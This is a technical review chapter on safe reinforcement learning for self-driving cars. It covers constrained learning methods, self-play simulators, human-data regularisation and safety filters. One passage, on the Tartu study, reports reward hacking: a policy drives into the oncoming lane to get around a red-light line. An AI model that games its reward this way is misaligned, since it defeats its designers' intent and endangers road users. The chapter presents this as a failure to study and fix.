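In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), Keswani and Bhattacharyya moved closer to real traffic by replaying recorded scenes in MetaDrive. The scenes came from Waymo's driving data and from nuPlan, a similar collection. They trained on 5,000 scenes from each source and tested on another 1,000. They examined whether a policy drives better with a *safety representation*, a prediction of how soon the next violation will occur. After each drive, the program labels every state with the number of steps until the next violation, up to 60. A second network learns to predict this number from the state, as a set of probabilities, and the policy receives the prediction along with its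 other inputs.

They tried this with five constrained algorithms. Each table entry gives the result without the prediction, then with it. A crash or leaving the road counts as 2.

| Algorithm | Success, Waymo | Cost, Waymo | Success, nuPlan | Cost, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO with damped multiplier | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
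| CPO | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| Alternating reward and cost updates | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| Fixed penalty above the limit (P3O) | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |

The prediction usually lowered the cost, but only P3O improved on both measures in both collections. CPO became more cautious and completed fewer trips. The prediction helped most clearly when Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors to the simulated lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. Even with small errors, ordinary CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10, while the cost for CPO with the prediction stayed below 3.

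Replaying the human drivers' recorded paths in the same scenes gave average costs of 0.16 and 0.07. The lowest cost of any learned policy was 1.15 in both collections, about 7 and 16 times higher, which is a large gap for policies trained to respect a cost limit. The differences between algorithms are also less certain than they look, because Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained each algorithm from four random starting points but their significance tests compare scenes. The tests therefore don't show how much the results would change with a new training run.

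Tetteh and Fleming found in September 2026 that this variation can be large. When they trained policies twice with the same settings, the rates of very costly episodes differed by about seven to eight percentage points. Their PPO-Lagrangian policies exceeded the cost limit in 18% of episodes on small, quiet maps and 39% on large, busy ones, even though the test scenes came from the training set.

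*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that compare learned policies with a hand-written rule. At two busy junctions with traffic lights, a simple car-following rule collided in 3% of trips and a Lagrangian learner in 21%. The paper's own method, the best of the learned policies, also collided in 3% of trips but drove faster than the rule. On a longer route with a roundabout, junctions and a motorway, the rule collided in 32% of trips and often ran red lights. Hand-written rules can therefore be hard to beat in situations that suit them, but the case for learning gets stronger as the route becomes more varied.

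In the same study, 2,000 training episodes on the long route produced about 556 collisions without a limit, 454 with the Lagrangian and 284 with the study's own method, which also predicts what other vehicles will do. At one dense junction, the Lagrangian learner crashed more often than the unconstrained one, 132 times against 110. The multiplier can only react to unsafe events that have already occurred, so a limit on the final policy does little to protect anyone early in training. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes training only on recorded drives, which avoids new collisions, but the policy may then behave badly in situations that the recordings rarely include.

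### Costs that come too late

In most of these simulators, the cost stays at zero until a collision. Qu and colleagues give the example of a stopped school bus with its stop sign out and children crossing. A careful driver slows down at once, but a car that drives past and happens to miss everyone receives zero cost.

The signal also weakens as the policy improves. A round of 20,000 steps contains 80 merges of 250 steps each. If the policy crashes once in 1,000 merges, 92% of rounds will contain no crash, and $\lambda$ will fall after each of them even though the true crash rate hasn't changed. When a crash does occur, the measured rate for that round is at least one in 80, more than twelve times the true rate, so $\lambda$ rises too much.

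A large multiplier also causes trouble because it scales the gradient that updates the policy. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that two Lagrangian methods for connected cars had exploding gradients and that their share of unsafe states kept rising and falling. The instability also appeared in tests that linked a vehicle to the simulation. A method without a growing multiplier learned more steadily, but every policy was trained from a single random starting point, so the comparison gives little evidence of how common the problem is.

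Engineers can damp the swings by updating the multiplier with a *PID* controller. The basic update responds only to the accumulated excess over the limit. The PID update also responds to the present excess and to how fast it is changing, so $\lambda$ can start to fall before the cost has dropped below the limit. Keswani and Bhattacharyya included this damped multiplier in their comparison, and it had both the lowest cost on the Waymo scenes and the lowest success rate before they added the prediction.

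Another remedy is to drop the multiplier and use a penalty that changes smoothly at the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x & x\ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x<0\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the estimated excess over the limit. Above the limit, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. Below it, the policy earns a small bonus that levels off at $\alpha$, so it gains from keeping a margin but hardly anything from extreme caution. This reduced violations on most of their simulated robot tasks. For driving in MetaDrive, however, they compared only rewards, which were similar to those of other methods.

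Neither change helps if the cost gives no warning of a crash. A more direct solution is to assign a cost to danger before a crash happens, and the computed methods from control engineering can measure that danger. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) turns a learned version of the reachability value function into a continuous cost that reflects the car's margin from obstacles and its stability in a skid. The learner then gets useful information at every step. But the quality of the cost depends on the vehicle model used to derive it, so this approach gives up part of the advantage of needing no model.

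Qu and colleagues instead ask a model that interprets images and text to rate how safe each scene looks. Tetteh and Fleming tested a simpler version with CLIP, a program that scores how well an image matches a description. Adding its scores to training reduced the share of episodes with very high cost from 31.6% to 19.4% on the busiest MetaDrive maps but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% on the quietest. In a racing simulator, the scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision, so they gave no warning. Some of the improvement on the busy maps may have come from driving less, since 28.6% of episodes with the scores had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without them. A low cost is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how far the car drove.

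### Limits on each state and on the worst episodes

The bold merging policy passed because good merges offset its crash. *Feasible Actor-Critic* prevents offsetting between situations by giving each state its own multiplier, $\lambda(s)$. In the notation of *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), it solves

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-Q(s,\pi_\theta(s))+\lambda(s)\big(Q_c(s,\pi_\theta(s))-d\big)\Big]$$

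where $Q$ and $Q_c$ are the expected future reward and cost from state $s$. The multiplier can be high beside a school bus and low on an empty road, so safe driving on the empty road can't make up for danger near the bus. However, $Q_c$ is still an average over what might happen next. If every merge starts from the same state, the bold policy passes this test too. A network also has to learn $\lambda(s)$ for a huge number of states, many of which it rarely sees. In the 2024 MetaDrive comparison, Feasible Actor-Critic had a cost of 3.29 per trip, higher than PPO-Lagrangian's 2.56.

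Risk-sensitive constraints avoid averaging cost over all episodes. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work that combined the Lagrangian with chance constraints and with *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst 5% of merges, the bold policy's CVaR is 20 and the gentler policy's is 1. A CVaR limit of 1 would rule out the bold policy and allow the gentler one, as most people would want.

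The designer still has to choose what fraction of the worst outcomes the CVaR covers. A policy that crashes once in 1,000 merges, and incurs no other cost, has a CVaR of only 0.4 for the worst 5%, so it passes. It would fail if the CVaR covered only the worst 0.1%, but a round of 80 merges is far too small to estimate that. Risk-sensitive limits express the goal much better than an average does, but they need more data about rare events.

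### The price of strict compliance

Theory gives a more precise idea of how much data a strict limit requires. Vaswani and colleagues studied problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions in which the learner can ask a simulator what follows any action in any state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, extended the results to a learner that has to play through whole episodes, as a car does. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs

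$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes if small violations are allowed,}\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if they are not}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the reward may fall short of the best possible. In the first case, the expected cost may also exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$. The *Slater constant* $\zeta$ is how far the expected cost of the safest policy falls below the limit.

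The first formula is encouraging, because learning without any limit takes the same number of episodes in the worst case. The second is larger by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$. To be sure of meeting the limit despite estimation errors, the learner has to aim below it by some margin $\Delta$. It could use the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes, which might lose up to $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. This loss is sure to stay within $\varepsilon$ only if $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. The learner therefore has to estimate costs $H/\zeta$ times more precisely, which takes $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as much data because precision improves only with the square root of the amount of data.

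The Slater constant can never exceed the limit, since costs are not negative. For merges of 250 steps and a limit of one crash in 20, the extra factor is at least 25 million. For a limit of one in a million, it is about $6\times10^{16}$. These figures describe the hardest problems of a given size, and a real merge may be much easier. The formulas also assume a finite list of states, whereas a car's speed and position vary continuously. Still, Vaswani and colleagues proved that in their setting no algorithm can avoid the extra factor in general.

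In these theorems, even "zero violation" means only that the final policy's expected cost is within the limit. A policy that crashes in one merge out of 20 has zero violation if the limit is 0.05. Liu and colleagues also bound violations during learning, but they add up the amounts above and below the limit over all episodes and count a violation only if the total is positive. Overcautious policies in some episodes can therefore offset crashes caused by dangerous policies in others.

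## The case for learning from crashes in simulation

A simulated crash injures nobody, and a computer can now simulate about a thousand years of driving in a day, which weakens the argument that accidents are too rare to learn from. The largest experiments of this kind rely on the amount of practice and add an ordinary crash penalty to the reward, without setting a limit on expected cost. The surrounding traffic comes from self-play, in which copies of the policy control all or many of the simulated road users.

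### One round of self-play

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. It is *batched*, meaning it advances many separate worlds in a single calculation. Eight graphics processors run 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The worlds are distorted or mirrored versions of eight artificial maps with 136 km of road in total. Each road user starts at a random place and must reach a random destination, sometimes through a few waypoints.

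A single neural network controls every simulated road user, from pedestrians to lorries. Every 0.3 seconds, it receives the state of the road user it is controlling, the nearby lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the sizes, positions and speeds of the 20 nearest road users. It then chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration. It doesn't receive the other road users' destinations or driving preferences, so it has to allow for several possibilities.

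At the start of each episode, the simulator gives every road user its own reward weights. Reaching a waypoint or the destination earns 1, and a collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, earns

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,|v|)$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. In a crash at 10 m/s, a driver with $\alpha=3$ loses 4 and a driver with $\alpha=0$ loses only 1. Other random weights apply to leaving the road, running red lights, uncomfortable acceleration and straying from the middle of the lane. The network receives its own weights as an input, so it can drive cautiously with one set and recklessly with another, and cautious cars get to practise among reckless ones. To make the traffic less predictable still, the simulator makes up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

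After 128 steps, the training program updates the network with PPO, the algorithm behind PPO-Lagrangian, but without the multiplier. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the future reward from each situation. The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse things turned out than the critic estimated, and PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Most driving is uneventful, so most advantages are close to zero. The program discards samples whose advantage is below 1% of the recent maximum, about 80% of the total. Feng and colleagues also discarded uneventful steps when they trained their attackers, but this program uses the critic's errors to choose which steps to keep. Discarding the other steps more than doubled the training speed and produced better policies.

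The updated network then controls every road user in the next round, so the surrounding traffic becomes more skilful as the network learns. A full training run takes a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km and 9,500 years of driving. It lasts less than ten days and costs less than \$8,000, at under \$5 per million kilometres. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got past the obstruction, and after 100 billion, all the cars got past it.

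These penalties are tiny. Under the 2016 argument, the penalty would have to be far above a billion, but here even the most cautious driver loses only 5 in a crash at 20 m/s. By a rough calculation from the published weights, stopping for one second lowers the discounted reward by about 0.006, partly because the car reaches its destination later and the learner discounts later rewards. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it removes a crash risk of more than about one in a thousand, ignoring rewards lost after the crash. Risks of that size show up quickly in a run this long, so the learner never has to measure a one-in-a-billion risk. But the reward also gives it little reason to remove much smaller risks when doing so delays the car. If the finished policy rarely crashes, that is an experimental result that the objective did not require.

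### Tests against other traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without further training. CARLA is a driving simulator with hand-designed hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. nuPlan and Waymax start from 8- to 15-second recordings of real traffic.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, standard test routes (score out of 100) | 93 | 90 |
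| CARLA, Longest6 routes (score out of 100) | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan (score out of 100) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (scenes with a collision) | 0.43% | 4.59% |

This is a strong result, because the earlier systems had each been trained or designed for one particular benchmark. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of the collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a benchmark vehicle drove into the car or the scene began with a collision already under way. They were judging their own system, but they released videos of every infraction.

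In both benchmarks the paper uses, the other vehicles start where real ones were, but a simple car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, then controls them. In Waymax, they at least keep to the paths that people drove. The paper's summary therefore somewhat overstates the tests' realism when it describes them as taking place "amidst human drivers". The results show that the policy can cope with traffic very different from copies of itself, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can negotiate with people.

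### 17.5 years between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also let the policy drive among copies of itself. On average, a car covered more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before an incident. They count any collision or departure from the road as an incident, however slight and whoever caused it. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers and one crash per 24,800 km from a study of San Francisco.

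The definition is stricter than the one behind police records, which leave out many minor collisions. The driving was much easier, though. All 50 cars in each world had the most cautious collision and off-road weights. The researchers removed the random errors in how the cars moved, restored ordinary traffic-light cycles, and added a safety margin by making every vehicle appear 10 cm larger on each side. Every vehicle was at least 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians or cyclists. Dividing the distance by the time gives an average speed of about 20 km/h.

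This experiment can't be used to calculate a road fatality rate, which counts deaths per distance travelled. Gigaflow detects when the outlines of two vehicles meet but does not simulate the impact, so it produces no data on injuries. Multiplying the incident rate by the share of real crashes that are fatal wouldn't work either, because that share depends on speed and on who gets hit, and the simulated traffic excluded the most vulnerable people.

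At such low rates, rare bugs in the simulator, when present, accounted for most of the remaining collisions and departures from the road. The team had to watch recordings of incidents to separate bad driving from faults such as millimetre-wide gaps in the map, and each round of repairs also improved the policies. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about real roads, where the car would also need to recognise its surroundings from sensors.

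### What the reward leaves out

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia described an attempt to build a similar system for their city. They used PufferDrive, a publicly available simulator, to train two policies on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. On three sets of CARLA routes, their policies scored between 17 and 30, while Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99.

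This is weak evidence against Gigaflow. The Tartu networks were a tenth of the size and had 57 and 630 years of practice, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. They had also not been trained on CARLA's maps, whereas Gigaflow had trained on variants of them. Matching Gigaflow's scores was not the study's aim. The study is more valuable for its detailed analysis of individual failures, most of which came from the policy that drove better.

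Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84% seemed to come from a mismatch between rules, because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the policy drove through the red light in a way that the simulator did not penalise. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the car for touching it, so the policy moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line.

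The published reward weights explain why the policy did this. In the tests, the penalty was 1 for crossing a red line and about 0.25 per second for driving against the traffic. A detour of less than four seconds therefore incurred a smaller penalty than running the light, although on a real road it would be far more dangerous. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, where a policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights even though its penalty was very similar, and Sisask and colleagues can't explain the difference.

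Stop signs were a simpler case because the reward included no penalty for failing to stop. The group left it out deliberately, since most stop lines in Tartu mean "give way". In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, the car drove through when it had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created danger. When the group staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the line from the policy changed who gave way in only one encounter.

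The policy had learned not to hit other cars, because collisions were penalized, but it had not learned who should go first, because either order earned the same reward. With pedestrians, too, the reward accounts only for contact. The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front, and either might frighten the pedestrian.

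Some good habits emerged without a specific reward. In 127 of 128 tests, a car that started in the wrong lane for a turn changed lanes in time, probably because turning across another lane risks a collision. In general, though, the learner acquires only the safe behavior that the reward encodes and any habits that help it earn that reward. Constrained methods have the same weakness, since a cost limit would not have closed the gap at the end of the red line. Mobileye's rules and the computed guarantees can also omit something, but people can read a written rule and notice the omission before the car drives.

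Larger penalties would not necessarily help. In the Tartu training data, cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no difference. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1, a tenth of the maximum, took part in 49% of collisions, and the other car's weight hardly mattered. Sisask and colleagues suggest a more specific penalty, for driving through the junction itself while the light is red. That would close this loophole, but the designer would still have to find others.

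### From perfect positions to camera images

Gigaflow and the Tartu policies receive the positions of other vehicles as numbers, while a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. Training a large camera-based network by self-play would be extremely slow because each step needs much more computation. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a simulator called Gigapixel and three stages of training.

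In the first stage, a small "teacher" network, given exact positions, learns by self-play for 25 billion steps, following Gigaflow's recipe. A larger "student" then drives every car in a simplified world of plain boxes for vehicles and strips for lanes. At each step, a copy of the simulator runs the teacher forward from the student's current situation, and the student learns to output the path the teacher takes. This technique, *DAgger*, lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes. In a test with a smaller camera network, DAgger reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images.

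The last stage replaces the boxes with real photographs. Rowe and colleagues pair each photograph with a box drawing of the same scene. They adjust the part of the student that processes images until the photograph and the drawing produce nearly the same internal signals, and leave the part that plans the path unchanged. When they let the planning part change too and stopped matching the internal signals, the score of a simpler version of the student fell from 33.2 to 15.8.

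The self-play student was tested in HUGSIM, a driving simulator that reconstructs real streets as realistic images. It scored 38.5 out of 100, while the same network trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7. Its collisions averaged 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitating network. For a given vehicle, that is about a seventh of the kinetic energy, a large difference for anyone the car hits. But average collision speed doesn't measure how often collisions occur. Extra simulated training data also raised the imitating network's score to 38.1, almost level with the student's.

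In the hardest HUGSIM scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the self-play student scored 21.6, below the imitating network's 32.5. Rowe and colleagues explain that the imitating network tends to drive fast and so escapes its attackers, while their student gives way and gets stuck. This explanation is reasonable, and it shows that a higher driving score does not always mean safer driving. The box world also lacks debris, bad weather and unusual obstacles. Finally, the teacher may react to a car that the student can't see, and the student can't learn that reaction from its images.

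### How much do the other learners add?

Self-play lets the policy experience the consequences of its own actions and surrounds it with other learners. Rowe and colleagues measured these two advantages separately, using the simpler version of their student. On HUGSIM, the student scored 18.6 after pure imitation, 30.1 when a single student practised among ordinary simulated traffic, and 33.2 when students drove all the cars. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice, and a smaller part came from having other learners in the traffic.

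*DriveZero* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi's EV division, takes a similar approach with a teacher and a camera-based student, but by default the teacher is the only learner in the simulation. Other vehicles replay recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The simulator occasionally makes a vehicle ahead brake at up to 10 m/s², a danger that is rare in the recordings. The reward multiplies six scores for qualities such as comfort, speed and time-to-collision, so a smooth ride can't make up for a dangerously short gap.

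With the settings that Xiaomi EV lists, the teacher gets about 330 years of practice. It scored 94.3 on the nuPlan test, where Gigaflow scored 93.8 after 9,500 years. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Xiaomi teacher practised in scenes from nuPlan's own recordings and Gigaflow did not. Still, it shows that a policy can reach this level without practising among other drivers that are also learning.

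Xiaomi EV also tried self-play and found that it helped only slightly on nuPlan. The company blames the benchmark, in which the other vehicles follow rules and a car gains nothing by interacting with them naturally. This is plausible, since nuPlan can hardly test how well a policy negotiates if the other vehicles don't negotiate. But by the same reasoning, success on nuPlan can't show that self-play is useful either. Xiaomi EV evidently thinks it is, because it turned self-play on for the version that it runs in a small fleet of real vehicles.

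The camera-based student learns from paths that the teacher drives from recorded moments, without driving in a simulator itself. It scored 39.4 on HUGSIM, or 46.6 with extra simulated scenes. In a separate test on recorded scenes, training on the teacher's paths gave a slightly lower score than training on the human drivers' own paths (93.6 against 93.9). The teacher's paths gave a higher score, 94.4, only after Xiaomi EV also had the teacher drive to destinations that the human driver had not chosen. Their advantage over human data therefore came from the ability to generate more examples rather than from better driving on the original route.

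Other work in 2026 tried different ways to connect self-play to cameras. According to Xiaomi EV, TerraTransfer matches an image network to an existing self-play policy, while Pictura renders images fast enough to run self-play on them directly.

### Mistakes that survive 100 billion steps

More self-play eventually helps very little. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had already completed 100 billion steps of self-play. They tested it on 1,000 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles, each with eight kinds of traffic. The policy reached its goal in 68% of runs and caused a collision in 3.8%. In 23% it ran out of time, often because it kept waiting for a gap. Learned policies can therefore be too conservative, as can methods that calculate worst cases. Another billion steps of self-play fixed only 4.9% of the timeouts.

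CounterPlay looks for the point where a failed attempt went wrong. Its critic estimates the car's prospects throughout the attempt. If the estimate peaked at 0.8 and had fallen to 0.2 by the time of the failure, the program returns to the last saved moment when the estimate was at least 0.5, halfway between the two. It then reruns the same policy from there in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. The policy can switch styles because it takes the reward weights as an input.

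The program keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it otherwise would not have, or sooner than it otherwise would have. It then repeats the attempt with new random choices to rule out luck, and 88% of the selected retries pass. Finally, the policy learns to drive that way under its normal reward weights, so in effect it learns when to be bolder rather than becoming bolder everywhere.

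With the same extra billion steps, CounterPlay fixed 45.9% of the timeouts. The policy caused collisions in 2.57% of runs, fewer than the original 3.75% but more than the 2.17% after ordinary self-play. Over the 8,000 runs, CounterPlay fixed about 760 more timeouts than ordinary self-play but led to about 32 more at-fault collisions, although the collision figures varied between training runs. Teaching the policy to imitate its own aggressive style throughout raised the collision rate to 4.46%, so it clearly matters when the policy imitates that style.

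The value of this trade depends on how much worse a crash is than a delay. The benchmark treats them as equal, since a run scores zero if the car causes a collision or arrives too late. On that basis, CounterPlay's overall score rose from 58.5 to 66.6, but if a crash counted as much as 25 timeouts, it would have almost no advantage over ordinary self-play. Wei and colleagues also did not measure what happened to the other vehicles in the final tests, so it's unclear whether the finished policy drives as considerately as the car did in the retries it learned from.

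### Customs that only copies share

Suppose two cars reach a junction together. If all drivers follow the same rule, whether it is to yield to the car on the right or to the car on the left, nobody crashes and the reward is the same. Self-play may therefore settle on either rule, and a policy that learns the one human drivers don't use will be dangerous among them. The Tartu policies show that this worry is realistic, since they often made cars on the main road give way to cars on the side road.

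Gigaflow's random reward weights partly address this problem by preventing a car from relying on everyone else to behave in one particular way. But all the driving styles come from one network and one list of rewards, so a human custom that serves none of those rewards may not appear in any style. In a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best system and 0.72 for the recorded human driving itself. Gigaflow's result is impressive for a policy trained without human driving data. But it scored only 0.26 for realistic speeds, while systems that had learned from human data scored between 0.33 and 0.48.

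A more direct remedy is to add a little human data. Engineers first train a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{h}}$, to imitate recorded drivers, then penalise the self-play policy for departing from it. A common form of the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{h}}(\cdot|s)\big)\big]$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. If the human-like policy gives way at a junction 95% of the time, a learner that does so 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.83, and one that does so 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.02.

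When two driving customs earn the same reward, even a small penalty for diverging from human driving can decide between them, so a small amount of data might be enough. The learner can still depart from human habits to prevent a crash, because the collision penalty outweighs the divergence penalty. SPICED, a 2026 method, works this way with a small set of human driving data. SPACeR, from 2025, uses a large pretrained model of human traffic as the reference and also rewards the learner for movements that are likely under that model.

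The evidence that human data makes such policies better drivers is mixed. Wei and colleagues added a version of SPICED to their trained policy and compared the result with that of the same amount of ordinary self-play. The average score rose from 68.2 to 69.9 in randomly chosen scenes and stayed at 58.7 in highly interactive ones. With replayed human traffic, it rose in the interactive scenes but fell from 66.1 to 62.7 in the randomly chosen ones. This was a hard test for the method because 100 billion steps of training had already shaped the policy's behavior. The benchmark measures progress, collisions, comfort and lane-keeping, but not whether a human driver could predict what the car will do.

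Human data could also help where nobody knows how to write the reward. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way properly at a line, but recordings show many drivers doing so. Even Rowe and colleagues, who trained without human paths, expect the most capable real-world policies to combine human data with learning in simulation. Recordings are least useful in emergencies, because a small collection contains hardly any. The reference policy's actions in emergencies are therefore mostly guesses, and a large $\beta$ would pull the learner towards them and away from what it had learned by crashing.

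## Safety filters around a learned policy

Self-play can make collisions rare in simulation, but it doesn't prove that the policy's next action will be safe. A safety filter adds that proof, within the limits of its model, by checking each action the policy proposes and overriding it only when the check fails. The planner in the 2016 merging car was an early example of such a filter.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reviews 47 studies, 18 of them about driving, in which a filter guarantees safety during and after training. It describes the filter's check as a function, written here as $\chi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the filter can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The filter may reject a safe action, but it never accepts an unsafe one as long as its model covers all possible traffic behaviour. Filter designs differ in what they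 do when $\chi(s,a) = 0$.

### One time step under three designs

Suppose the merging car's policy gives a probability of 0.6 to moving left, 0.1 to speeding up, 0.2 to carrying on and 0.1 to slowing down. A lorry is alongside, and the filter can verify only the last two as safe.

*Action masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. It sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others:

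$$\pi_m(a|s)=\frac{\chi(s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a'}\chi(s,a')\,\pi(a'|s)}$$

The car now carries on with probability 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds, and slows down with probability one-third. To build the mask, the filter has to check every action at every step, which is practical for five manoeuvres but not for a continuous range of steering angles.

*Action replacement* lets the policy choose first, checks only that choice and substitutes a safe action if the check fails. The substitute can come from a fallback controller. If the fallback is to slow down, the car slows down with probability 0.8 and carries on with probability 0.2. The substitute can also be a verified action picked at random, which changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55. A fallback requires the least computation, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute the full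 set of safe actions.

*Action projection* replaces the proposed action with the closest safe one. It needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits continuous controls. The barrier-function controller described earlier works this way. For example, it changed a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² into braking at 2.5 m/s², whereas a fallback controller might have braked at 8 m/s².

The filter's design affects which actions the policy practises. Projection moves every rejected proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the policy practises more there and less in the middle. A fallback gives it many examples of the fallback action, while random replacement makes it explore more widely. Masking keeps the policy's relative preferences among the safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues also propose a mask for continuous controls, which squeezes the full range of actions into the safe range.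 This mask needs both ranges to have the same centre, so it does not fit the braking example, where the safe accelerations are all at one end.

The comparison covered two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, and five learning algorithms. All the designs kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average despite being the simplest. Neither task involves other road users, so the ranking may not carry over to traffic.

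### What to tell the learner

When the filter overrules the policy, the training program can store either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating, the filter brakes instead, and the merge goes well. If the program stores the proposed action, the learner attributes the good result to accelerating. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed action, because storing the proposed one assigns outcomes to actions the car never took.

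The objection is weaker if the car will always have the filter, because proposing to accelerate in that state will then lead to braking and a good merge, so the learner's estimate is correct. Storing the executed action causes a different problem, because the learner then trains on an action that its policy did not choose. Krasowski and colleagues expect this approach to suit algorithms that can learn from any recorded experience better than algorithms such as PPO, which rely on data from the current policy. Masking removes the need to decide which action to store, since the car always executes the one that the policy chose.

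*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed action, to train the policy, and the executed action, to train a model of how the system moves.

Storing the proposed action can stop learning. In the braking example, projection turns every proposal from gentle braking to full acceleration into the same braking at 2.5 m/s². These proposals have the same result, so the learner gets no signal about which way to change them. Researchers call this *action aliasing*. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. A proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s² is 3.5 m/s² away from the executed action, and a proposal to hold the speed is 2.5 m/s² away. The second gets a smaller penalty, so the policy learns to move towards braking.

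*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with and without the penalty. Without it, four of ten training runs stalled from the start. With it, none of ten stalled when the critic learned from proposed actions, and one of ten did when the critic learned from executed actions. This is reasonable evidence for the penalty, but a difference of one run is too small to show which action to store. Learning from executed actions also made training about six times slower, because the program had to solve an optimisation problem for every action it evaluated.

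A designer who adds a penalty also has to tune its size. In one set of runs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), the filter intervened 170 times on average without a penalty and about once with a small one. When the penalty was two to four times larger than the best setting, the filter intervened 39 to 51 times on average, with wide variation between runs, and the policies earned much less reward.

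*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) gives the learner more precise information by calculating how a small change in the proposed action would change the filter's output. The training program uses this to adjust the policy so that its actions need fewer and smaller corrections.

### A mask for turning left

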